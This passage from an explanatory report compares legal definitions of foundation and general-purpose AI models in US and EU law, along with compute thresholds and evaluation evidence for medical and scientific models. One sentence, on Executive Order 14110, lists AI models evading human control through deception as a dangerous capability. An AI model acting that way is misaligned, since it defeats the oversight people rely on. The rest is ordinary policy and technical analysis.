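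The review also criticizes RETFound's developers for testing predictions of heart disease and stroke on UK Biobank after pretraining on it. This criticism is mistaken, since Zhou and colleagues list no UK Biobank images in the pretraining data and used UK Biobank as an external test. The concern applies better to their internal tests, because those patients and most of the pretraining images came from Moorfields, and the two sets cover overlapping years.

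Kishore and Navaneethan require a foundation model to have broad pretraining without a single clinical label, several downstream tasks, and demonstrated transfer to something absent from pretraining. They define broad data as around a million images or other units, as "a guide, not a cut-off". Retinal models called foundation models often use far fewer. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists ten models, with image collections ranging from 102,468 OCT scans to 3.4 million images of several kinds. RETFound's photograph model comes close to a million on retinal images alone. RETFound-Green has about one-thirteenth of that number in retinal images, but 142 times that number if DINOv2's photographs count.

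## What the label triggers in law

Researchers can leave "broad data" and "a wide range of tasks" to judgement, but a company has to know whether it must publish a report or could face a fine. Lawmakers have therefore added numbers to the definition or replaced the term. In the American texts, developers have almost no duties just because their model counts as a foundation model. The duties depend on a further test of compute, risk, use or revenue. The European Union (EU) attaches duties to the status itself, although its AI Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models".

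### American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

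The parameter clause had little practical effect, because the duty to report to the government depended on compute. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A model could therefore trigger reporting but have too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model. For example, training a protein model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Yet the order imposed the duty on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models".

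President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not use the term "foundation model" or give any figure for size or compute. It concerns "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency is to identify by a classified test of a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model. The order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to settle the threshold.

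Some members of Congress still want a parameter count. Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) on 26 March 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill copies much of Biden's definition but lowers the threshold to one billion parameters and loosens it by saying only that a foundation model "generally contains" at least that many.

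The word "generally" makes this clause hard to apply. A single model has one parameter count, so it can't "generally" contain a billion. The drafters seem to have taken a description of the class and made it a condition for each model, much as Ochi and colleagues did with Schneider's table. The bill calls its five conditions "requirements", which suggests that a model with 900 million parameters would not qualify. But then "generally" would add nothing, and courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect. Biden's order used "generally" only for self-supervision, so its size condition was firm, though imprecise about where "tens of billions" begins.

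California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, defines a foundation model without a size test. The model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The statute defines "frontier models" as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer.

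### How the EU changed the name

California's wording is close to a definition that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, so models with no single purpose did not fit well. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. Parliament responded by adding rules for foundation models, defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. SB 53 has the same three parts but leaves out "at scale".

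In negotiations with the member states, Parliament gave up the term "foundation model". The final act, adopted in June 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models instead. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. Training on large amounts of data using self-supervision is an example, not a condition, because the definition introduces it with "including where". Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market are exempt.

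| Text | Data | Self-supervision | Parameters | Generality and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's position, 2023 | broad, at scale | not mentioned | not mentioned | designed for generality of output; adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 (rescinded) | broad | generally | at least tens of billions | wide range of contexts; strong at dangerous tasks, or easily made so |
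| AI Act, Article 3(63), 2024 | large amount, as an example | as an example | not mentioned | significant generality; competent at a wide range of distinct tasks |
| SB 53, 2025 | broad data set | not mentioned | not mentioned | designed for generality of output; adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks |
| H.R. 8094, 2026 bill | broad | generally | generally at least 1 billion | designed for generality of output; wide range of contexts, tasks or outputs |

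The change from "adaptable to" to "competently performing" matters more than the new name. BERT and most pathology encoders do little useful work until someone adds a classifier or fine-tunes them. They are adaptable, but it is doubtful that they competently perform many tasks without such changes. Stanford's researchers rejected "general-purpose model" in 2021 because it suggested a finished product, but a law about products on the market has more reason to use the term.

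"Generality of output", which appears in the Parliament's, California's and the House bill's definitions, is also hard to apply to encoders. RETFound always outputs a list of numbers. One can argue that the list is general because it serves many purposes, or that the phrase was written for models that produce text and pictures. None of the texts specifies which reading is correct.

#### A billion parameters, or 10²³ operations

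Article 3(63) does not mention size, but the act's recital 98 does. Recitals explain a law's provisions and guide their interpretation but do not create duties themselves. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes recital 98, which states that generality could depend on the number of parameters, among other things. Under the recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general.

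A model that meets all the recital's conditions should count, but one with 900 million parameters isn't excluded just because of its size. The recital also sets no condition on the variety of the data, so read literally, it covers Prov-GigaPath, whose tile encoder has 1.13 billion parameters and learned by self-supervision from 1.4 billion tiles of tissue.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replace the parameter count with an "indicative criterion". To meet it, a model must have been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and be able to generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

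The threshold is meant to match the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Among the Commission's own unnamed examples, though, Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the line, while Model C has only 600 million and lies above it:

Model A: 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Model C: 6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

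Model C is smaller but processed eleven times as many tokens. Recital 98 supports counting Model A and does not address Model C, whereas the guidelines' criterion weighs against counting Model A and in favour of counting Model C.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that an earlier draft set the line at 10²² FLOP. The Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote. Several of the draft's reference models had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided they did not represent the models the act should cover. The line therefore depends partly on which developers the Commission wanted to regulate.

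The Commission uses the output condition as a proxy for the range of tasks. It reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. This resembles the cross-field reading of "a wide range of tasks", which favours language models. The Commission gives a model of weather or physical systems trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a model outside the rules, so most of the models that Choi and colleagues assessed would be outside too.

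The guidelines allow exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both parts of the criterion, since it produces text, but the guidelines exclude it because it does one narrow job. A model that misses the criterion can "exceptionally" count if it is general and competent enough. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

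The EU amended the act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the main changes as later deadlines, clearer powers for supervisors and measures to help apply the rules. It does not list a change to the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

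### What a developer owes

SB 53 does not require developers to report on foundation models that are not frontier models, though it encourages frontier developers to report serious safety incidents involving them. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize its risk assessments.

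H.R. 8094 would work in a similar way. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to write disclosure rules for "covered entities". A company is covered if it offers a foundation model that meets any one of these conditions:

- it performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, consumer protection, civil rights or public health, among other things;
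- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- users download it more than 10 million times a month;
- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Covered companies would have to disclose where their training data came from, how much computing power they used, and how their models perform on subjects such as medicine and lending. "Fully open-source" models would be exempt, though the bill does not define the phrase.

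Under the EU's AI Act, any provider of a general-purpose AI model, however small the company, must document the model for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duty if they meet certain conditions. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk.

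A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall in the EU's strictest class but would not be a frontier model in California. A hospital that fine-tunes a general-purpose model probably won't become its provider under the EU rules. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, that normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the hospital would have to use more than 10²³ FLOP.

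These EU duties began on 2 August 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

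### Five models under the definitions

Applying each of these choices to the same models shows how much the choice matters. Many researchers consider BERT, RETFound and Prov-GigaPath foundation models, and GPT-3 is one of Stanford's original examples. The frontier model in the comparison is a general language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, whose developer used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers often keep the real figures secret.

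RETFound's developers did not publish a FLOP count, but the hardware they used sets an upper limit. The European Commission suggests the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where *N* is the number of processors, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each processor and *U* the share of that speed actually achieved. One RETFound model took 112 days of A100 time, and an A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ of the relevant operations a second. Setting *U* to 100%, which no real training run reaches, gives

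112 × 86,400 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is less than a thirtieth of 10²³, and the true figure is probably much lower. The 300-million-parameter encoder processed about 49 patches from each of 904,170 photographs on each of 800 passes. At six operations per parameter per patch, that comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, plus a smaller amount for the decoder. Neither figure includes the earlier training on everyday photographs that produced RETFound's starting weights. That stage would have needed more than thirty times the upper limit for the retinal stage's compute to change the result, but it used only about one and a half times as many images.

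Whether GPT-3 can be shown to exceed the EU line depends on the source. The Stanford report's figure of more than 1,000 petaFLOP/s-days shows only that training took more than 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is just under the line. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, repeats a reported figure of about 300 billion words of training text, a number OpenAI gave in tokens. With 175 billion parameters, that many tokens implies about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the line.

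| Model | Executive Order 14110 | H.R. 8094 | SB 53 | AI Act, as the 2025 guidelines apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (340 million parameters in its larger version; at most about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP) | no, too small | doubtful, under a billion | arguable; not a frontier model | no |
| RETFound (300 million; at most about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP) | no, too small | doubtful on size and breadth | doubtful on breadth; not a frontier model | no |
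| Prov-GigaPath tile encoder (1.13 billion; FLOP uncertain) | no, too small | arguable; large enough, breadth disputed | arguable, breadth disputed; not a frontier model | probably not, despite recital 98 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion; about 3 × 10²³ FLOP) | large enough, but danger doubtful; no report due | yes; duties depend on risk and use | yes; not a frontier model | yes, below the systemic-risk line |
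| Frontier language model (hundreds of billions; over 10²⁶ FLOP) | very probably; report due | yes, with duties | yes, a frontier model | yes, with presumed systemic risk |

The definitions agree on the frontier model and largely on GPT-3. They disagree, or are unclear, about the specialist models and BERT. Prov-GigaPath's result under the guidelines depends mainly on its output, which is neither language nor pictures. Its compute is harder to estimate. Processing each of its 1.4 billion tiles once, at roughly 200 patches a tile, takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but self-supervised training usually processes several altered copies of each tile and may go through the tiles more than once.

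The billion-parameter clause in H.R. 8094 would also divide pathology encoders in a way that has little to do with their usefulness. Prov-GigaPath meets the threshold, while CONCH (86 million parameters) and Virchow2 (632 million), which took the top two places in Neidlinger and colleagues' comparison, fall short. This would seldom affect anyone's duties, since a pathology encoder is unlikely to have 10 million monthly users or to need 10²⁶ operations. Its developer would be covered only if the regulator thought its tasks could pose a significant national risk.

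### Why lawmakers use numbers anyway

Parameter count and compute are poor measures of how broad a model is, and most lawmakers who use them know this. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. It still uses compute because it sees no way to list all the tasks a general-purpose model must perform, and because many companies need a test that is simple to check.

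From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The definition of "foundation model" is not up for review, which makes sense because few duties depend on it.

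A numerical threshold serves the first of these aims well. A company planning to train a language model with 2 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens can work out beforehand that training will take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP and that the EU criterion will probably apply. It cannot be as confident that the finished model will show "significant generality". Anderljung and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2023, when they suggested judging the breadth of training data before training began.

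Compute is harder for outsiders to check because they need the developer's records. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the actual figure for a model reported at 9 × 10²² FLOP could be above the threshold. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies that publish accounts, but it shows only which companies can pay for compliance. The number of users measures how many people depend on a model, but nobody knows it before release. The classified benchmark in Trump's order comes closest to measuring the danger that worries the government, but developers cannot run it before the model exists, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

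Fixed thresholds go out of date as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. To allow for this, the Commission can revise its guidelines, and H.R. 8094 would let the Federal Trade Commission change the thresholds for users, downloads and compute. But changing the billion-parameter threshold in the bill's definition would take another act of Congress.

A threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just under it. One way is distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". The European Commission does not require the student's developer to count the compute used to train the teacher, so a company could use 5 × 10²² FLOP on the student and remain below 10²³ even if the teacher had taken a hundred times as much. The Commission could still treat the student as an exception if it proved general enough, but then the company would lose the certainty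 that the threshold was supposed to provide. Other loopholes are easier to close. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the revenue test by moving its model to a small subsidiary.

Legal size thresholds leave their biggest gaps outside language models. Biden's order addressed one gap by setting a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither SB 53 nor the House bill has an equivalent. H.R. 8094 would have covered companies report how their models perform on loan decisions. But a strict reading of its size clause would exclude TabPFN-3, which has fewer than 60 million parameters, even though people use models of this kind for credit scoring.

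Defenders of this approach argue that other laws can cover specialist uses. A lender must obey lending law whether its software contains a foundation model or a simple formula. A regulator of foundation models can then concentrate on systems whose uses nobody can list in advance. Medical devices are a good test of the argument because regulators already review each one.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software and publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorized. In 2025 the FDA wrote there that it would "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that incorporate foundation models. It described these models as ranging from large language models to "multimodal architectures", which handle more than one type of data, such as images and text. When the agency updated its lists on 10 July 2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's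 Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* also described the tagging as a future plan.

The plan gives no threshold for data, parameters or tasks, and it is unclear which devices would be tagged. The FDA first refers to "foundation models", but then says the tags would help people recognize when a device has functions based on large language models. A device built on RETFound would contain what ophthalmologists call a foundation model, but no language model. It would get a tag if the FDA tags devices that use any foundation model, but not if it tags only those that use language models.

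The devices could also be hard to find. The FDA compiles its AI list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in authorization summaries. If it did the same for foundation models, a company that wrote "foundation model" in its summary would get a tag, while another that described the same encoder as a "pretrained vision transformer" might not. Companies also use the term loosely. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, from a consultancy for makers of medical software, describes foundation models as large-scale models pretrained on vast amounts of "unlabeled or loosely labeled data". Under that description, people could disagree about whether to tag RETFound-Green, which was trained on 75,000 retinal images.

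The label does not itself change the type of review a device gets. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that whether the FDA regulates a piece of software depends on whether its function makes it a medical device. The type of review then depends mainly on the intended use and its risks. Two companies selling software that detects diabetic retinopathy would both have to show that their product works for that use, even if one had fine-tuned RETFound and the other an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet. The FDA presents tagging as a way to inform buyers and patients, not as a new category of review.

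The underlying technology can still affect what reviewers ask. Many companies get a device authorized by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and a different technology can raise new questions about safety. A chatbot that answers any medical question is harder to test than a classifier with five possible outputs. That difficulty comes from what the chatbot can do, whether or not anyone calls the model a foundation model.

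The specialist medical model RETFound is probably not a general-purpose AI model under the Commission's guidelines, but a diagnostic product built on it could be a "high-risk" AI system if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products will apply from August 2028. These requirements will depend on the product's medical use, regardless of what its maker calls the underlying model.

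## What the label demands of evaluation

A regulator reviewing a diagnostic product asks whether it works for its stated use. A good score on that one task does not support any of the further claims a developer makes by calling the model inside the product a foundation model: that pretraining has made it a good starting point for many tasks, that users will need fewer labelled examples, and that adapting it is worth the effort compared with using something simpler.

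### From the promise to the tests

Suppose a new encoder scores 0.90 at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The score might be high because the task is easy. To find out, the developer can train a simpler network using only the same labelled X-rays. This supervised baseline needs as much tuning as the encoder, because almost any model looks good compared with a poorly tuned one.

If the encoder performs better, the developer still needs Hallin's comparison with a network that starts untrained, to show that the improvement comes from the pretraining and not from the network's design.

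The result can also depend on how the model is adapted and how many labels are available. On one small set of retinal photographs, RETFound did much better with a linear probe than with fine-tuning, and in another test it outperformed ResNet-50 only when labels were scarce. A developer therefore needs to try at least two forms of adaptation and several training-set sizes, say 50, 500 and 5,000 images.

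The pretraining data must also exclude the test images, even if they are unlabeled. This is difficult because some datasets contain images from others. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* lists 146 three-dimensional datasets, of which 18 are clearly duplicates or variants of others.

A claim of breadth requires all of this on several different tasks, and even then one ranking may not suit every user. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues score models for tabular data on six dimensions, including privacy, fairness and the amount of data a model needs. The rankings for iron-deficiency screening and heart-failure prediction differed because the two uses call for different priorities.

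### Genomics, satellite images and forecasting

Many developers of specialized foundation models compare them only with other foundation models. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, call this an "echo chamber" and supply the missing supervised baselines for more than fifty tasks.

They wrote two automatic procedures that use only the labelled data for the task at hand. DASHA, for DNA and satellite images, starts from an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small filters along its input. It searches for the best width and spacing of the filters in each layer, then tunes the training settings. Auto-AR, for forecasting, fits a linear autoregression, a method about a century old:

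next value = c + φ₁ × (latest value) + φ₂ × (the value before it) + … + φ₅₁₂ × (the 512th most recent value)

This forecaster has at most 513 parameters. The table gives average scores. Higher scores are better for DNA and satellite images, and lower ones for forecasting.

| Field | Best pretrained model | Xu and colleagues' procedure | Standard baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 18 tasks | 0.725 (Caduceus-PH, 1.9 million parameters) | 0.761 (DASHA, up to 10.5 million) | 0.694 (Wide ResNet) |
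| Satellite images, 9 tasks | 78.80 (DOFA-Large, 337 million) | 77.85 (DASHA, up to 32.4 million) | 73.97 (Wide ResNet) |
| Forecasting, 28 tasks | 0.538 (TTM, 5 million) | 0.551 (Auto-AR, 513) | 0.896 (Auto-ARIMA) |

DASHA clearly had the best average score on DNA, mostly because of its results on one group of tasks about chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. It barely led by average rank, at 3.69 to 3.81 for a 500-million-parameter model from the Nucleotide Transformer family. On satellite images, the best pretrained models were slightly ahead, and larger versions beat smaller ones. The pretrained models' true lead may be bigger, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them themselves and got lower scores on older benchmarks than the developers had reported.

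The forecasting results show how much the choice of baseline matters. TTM's error is 40% lower than that of Auto-ARIMA, a standard automatic method that usually uses only about five past values, but only 2.4% lower than that of Auto-AR, which can use 512. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that tuned autoregression matches or beats every open-source foundation model for forecasting. This slightly overstates their case, since TTM is ahead on three of four summary measures in their own results.

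They also repeated the comparison with a fifth of the labelled data, where pretraining should help most. Only one pretrained model beat the baseline on satellite images, and only one in forecasting. Two beat it on DNA, where the weakest of the three models they retested became the strongest. A ranking made with plentiful labels can therefore fail to hold for a user who has few.

These experiments are more useful for deciding whether to use a pretrained model than for isolating the effect of pretraining, because most of the baselines also differ from the pretrained models in design. The experiments cover only models from 2024 and earlier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that biologists often use DNA models for exploration rather than prediction. The scores in the table don't measure how useful the models are for exploration.

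### Guessing what a cell will do

A sharper dispute concerns models of single cells. Biologists can measure how active each gene in a cell is, then turn one gene up or down, which is called a perturbation, and measure again. There are far too many combinations of perturbations to test them all, so a model that could predict the results would save much laboratory work. Developers have pretrained models such as scGPT and Geneformer on tens of millions of cells, partly to make such predictions.

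Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, a paper in *Nature Methods*, tested five of these foundation models and two other neural networks. Their main dataset covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes that other researchers had switched up in a line of leukaemia cells. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then asked for predictions on the other half, repeating this with five random splits. One baseline just added up the separate effects of genes A and B:

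prediction = activity with A up + activity with B up − normal activity

The additive baseline used no data on pairs, yet every neural network had a substantially larger error. This baseline cannot predict which pairs have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their individual effects, but no network was better at finding those pairs than a second baseline that always predicted no change.

None of the networks consistently beat a linear model, or even the average of the training results, on single genes absent from training. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then put gene embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation into the linear model. This version did as well as or better than scGPT itself, but it did not consistently beat a linear model using embeddings computed from the small training set. Pretraining on perturbation results from another cell line consistently helped. The data used to pretrain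 these foundation models may therefore have been the wrong kind for this task, regardless of how much there was.

The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which Geneformer's developers had deliberately left out of pretraining. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers of every model to review their code. The developers of CPA, one of the two other networks, submitted a correction that worsened its results, so the paper reports the original ones.

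#### The replies

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already answered a similar criticism over a different task, recognizing cell types. Their *Reply to: Deeper evaluation of a single-cell foundation model* defended their model scBERT against a comparison with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They pointed out that scBERT can label a cell of an unfamiliar type "unknown", whereas logistic regression has to assign one of the types it was trained on. This fairly shows that one score measures only one ability. It is weaker as a defence of scBERT, since logistic regression also gives each type a probability, and a user could label a cell "unknown" when all its probabilities are low.

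The main objection to the perturbation results is about how researchers score predictions. For example, four genes might have activity levels of 5, 3, 8 and 1 in normal cells and 5, 3, 6 and 1 after a perturbation. A model that predicts no change misses the only effect, but its prediction has a correlation of 0.97 with the outcome. Scoring the predicted *change* avoids this problem, but if many perturbations have similar effects, a model can do well by predicting the average effect every time.

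*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* argues that such problems largely explain the poor results. It checks 13 measures on 14 datasets and concludes that several common ones, including squared error, often poorly distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. On better-calibrated measures, neural networks beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive one. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had tried several measures and got the same ranking, but those measures included types that this paper considers unreliable.

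#### Results from 2026

In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models. On the single-gene results from the gene-pair dataset, they too saw little benefit from foundation models. Clear differences appeared on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. In one cell line, a very simple predictor using the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between guessing the average and the limit set by experimental error. Combining many embeddings reached that limit in two of the four lines.

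The ten best embeddings all drew on existing knowledge, such as maps of which genes and proteins interact or written descriptions of genes, and none came from a model pretrained on cells. Among the models that were pretrained on cells, scGPT and the larger versions of AIDO.Cell clearly beat a simple statistical summary of normal cells, but Geneformer and TranscriptFormer ranked below it. The paper's title is accurate if a model trained on an interaction map counts as a foundation model. A reader who reserves the term for large models pretrained on cells would draw a much more modest conclusion from the same results. Cole and colleagues work for GenBio AI, which makes AIDO.Cell, though the company's models did not rank first.

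They also ran an especially useful check on a related task. They replaced a network's gene embeddings with arbitrary labels that carried no biological information, and by most measures its performance barely changed, so the embeddings could not have been the reason it did well.

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, September 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures. The fine-tuned foundation models pulled their predictions towards the average and underestimated how much some pairs of genes strengthen each other's effects. No method worked consistently on new cell types. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) reports that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of the usual test cases, so an overall average hides the cases where a better model could matter. The evidence no longer supports a blanket claim that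 foundation models fail at predicting perturbation responses, and there is even less support for claiming that they succeed in general.

### One encoder, many products

Bommasani and colleagues' idea of homogenization gives a further reason for testing. Suppose a hospital uses 20 diagnostic products, and each has a 5% chance of failing when the hospital buys a new scanner. On average, one will fail. If the products fail independently, most of the others will probably keep working. If all 20 share an encoder that cannot handle the new scanner's images, they have a 5% chance of all failing together. The average number of failures is the same, but the hospital can no longer use one product to check another.

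Testing each product may not reveal the problem. A training set might have equal numbers of tumour and normal slides, with 90% of the tumour slides from hospital A and 90% of the normal ones from hospital B. The hospitals' slides look different because their stains and scanners differ. A classifier that learned only to recognize the hospital would be right 90% of the time on new slides from the same mixture, but would do no better than guessing at a third hospital.

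This mistake is easy to make with pathology encoders. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten and found that all strongly reflected which hospital a slide came from. When they misclassified a cancer, the cause was often similar-looking images of other cancers from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings of nine of the ten with 93–99% accuracy.

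Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, measured how much the embeddings of ten encoders reflect the hospital a tile came from, and tried to fix the problem. Their robustness index is high when tiles with similar embeddings tend to share a type of tissue or cancer, and low when they tend to share a hospital. The index covers 34 hospitals in three collections, including Camelyon, which has lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals.

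| Encoder | Camelyon, before repair | Average, before repair | Average, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.886 | 0.918 |

When software sorted Phikon-v2's Camelyon embeddings into groups, the groups matched the hospitals fairly well (0.46, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance) but matched the presence of tumour no better than chance (0.00). Three hospitals that used the same scanner model merged into one group. After the repair, the match was 0.01 for hospitals and 0.67 for tumour, although Filiot and colleagues had used no slides from these hospitals in the repair.

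A large encoder could still have the fault. Prov-GigaPath is about thirteen times the size of H0-mini but scored well below H0-mini's index of 0.814. The repair also raised the average score on 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues, who work for Waiv, a company that develops such encoders, state that the repair involved no trade-off. This is true of the averages but not of every model and benchmark. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), from November, also reports gains for every encoder, most of which approached an index of about 0.9. An average can hide weaknesses, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which examines individual samples, found no encoder that was robust throughout.

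The fault affects products built on the encoder. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour, even the best models lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few such slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss. Product developers can do this themselves, but few can retrain the encoder. The encoder's developers can fix it once for everyone, but the fix changes the embeddings, so each product then needs a refitted classifier and a new test.

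Models outside pathology can also inherit faults from the models they are built on. In the brain-imaging review, 28% of the models use an image encoder built on SAM and 14% use one built on CLIP.

### What gets counted

Anyone who counts foundation models must first choose a definition, and that choice can change the count more than the data do. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* introduces the FutureTech AI in Science Database. Its compilers at MIT chose 1,629 models that were costly to develop and widely reused. They did not require self-supervision or a minimum size, so the database includes AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, which were trained to classify labelled photographs.

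By this definition, 1.5% of scientific papers in 2024 used or customized a foundation model. Nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted had fewer than a billion parameters. With a billion-parameter threshold, the share would be roughly 0.4%, assuming one model per paper. Requiring self-supervision would exclude much of the adoption in the early years, when the three photograph classifiers were especially popular, so growth since then would look steeper.

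The definition of a foundation model also affects statistics on openness. Of the models in the database, 48% have weights that anyone can download, 8.6% have restricted access, 26% were never released, and the rest lack documentation. An unreleased model is hard to call reusable, since only its developer can reuse it. Excluding unreleased models raises the open share to about 65%. Among the models that scientists adopted from 2019 on, the open share is 78%.

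The brain-imaging review uses a different rule. It starts from broad data, self-supervision and demonstrated adaptability, then sets its own test of breadth. A model passes if its training data cover at least two types of scan, two organs including the brain, *or* two brain diseases. A network trained on brain scans of tumours and strokes would therefore pass. The reviewers excluded 19 papers that did not introduce a brain foundation model by this definition and ended up with 86 models. Their own percentages allow a rough estimate of what stricter rules would have left:

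| Rule | Models left |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three kinds of breadth | 86 |
| At least two types of scan | about 67 |
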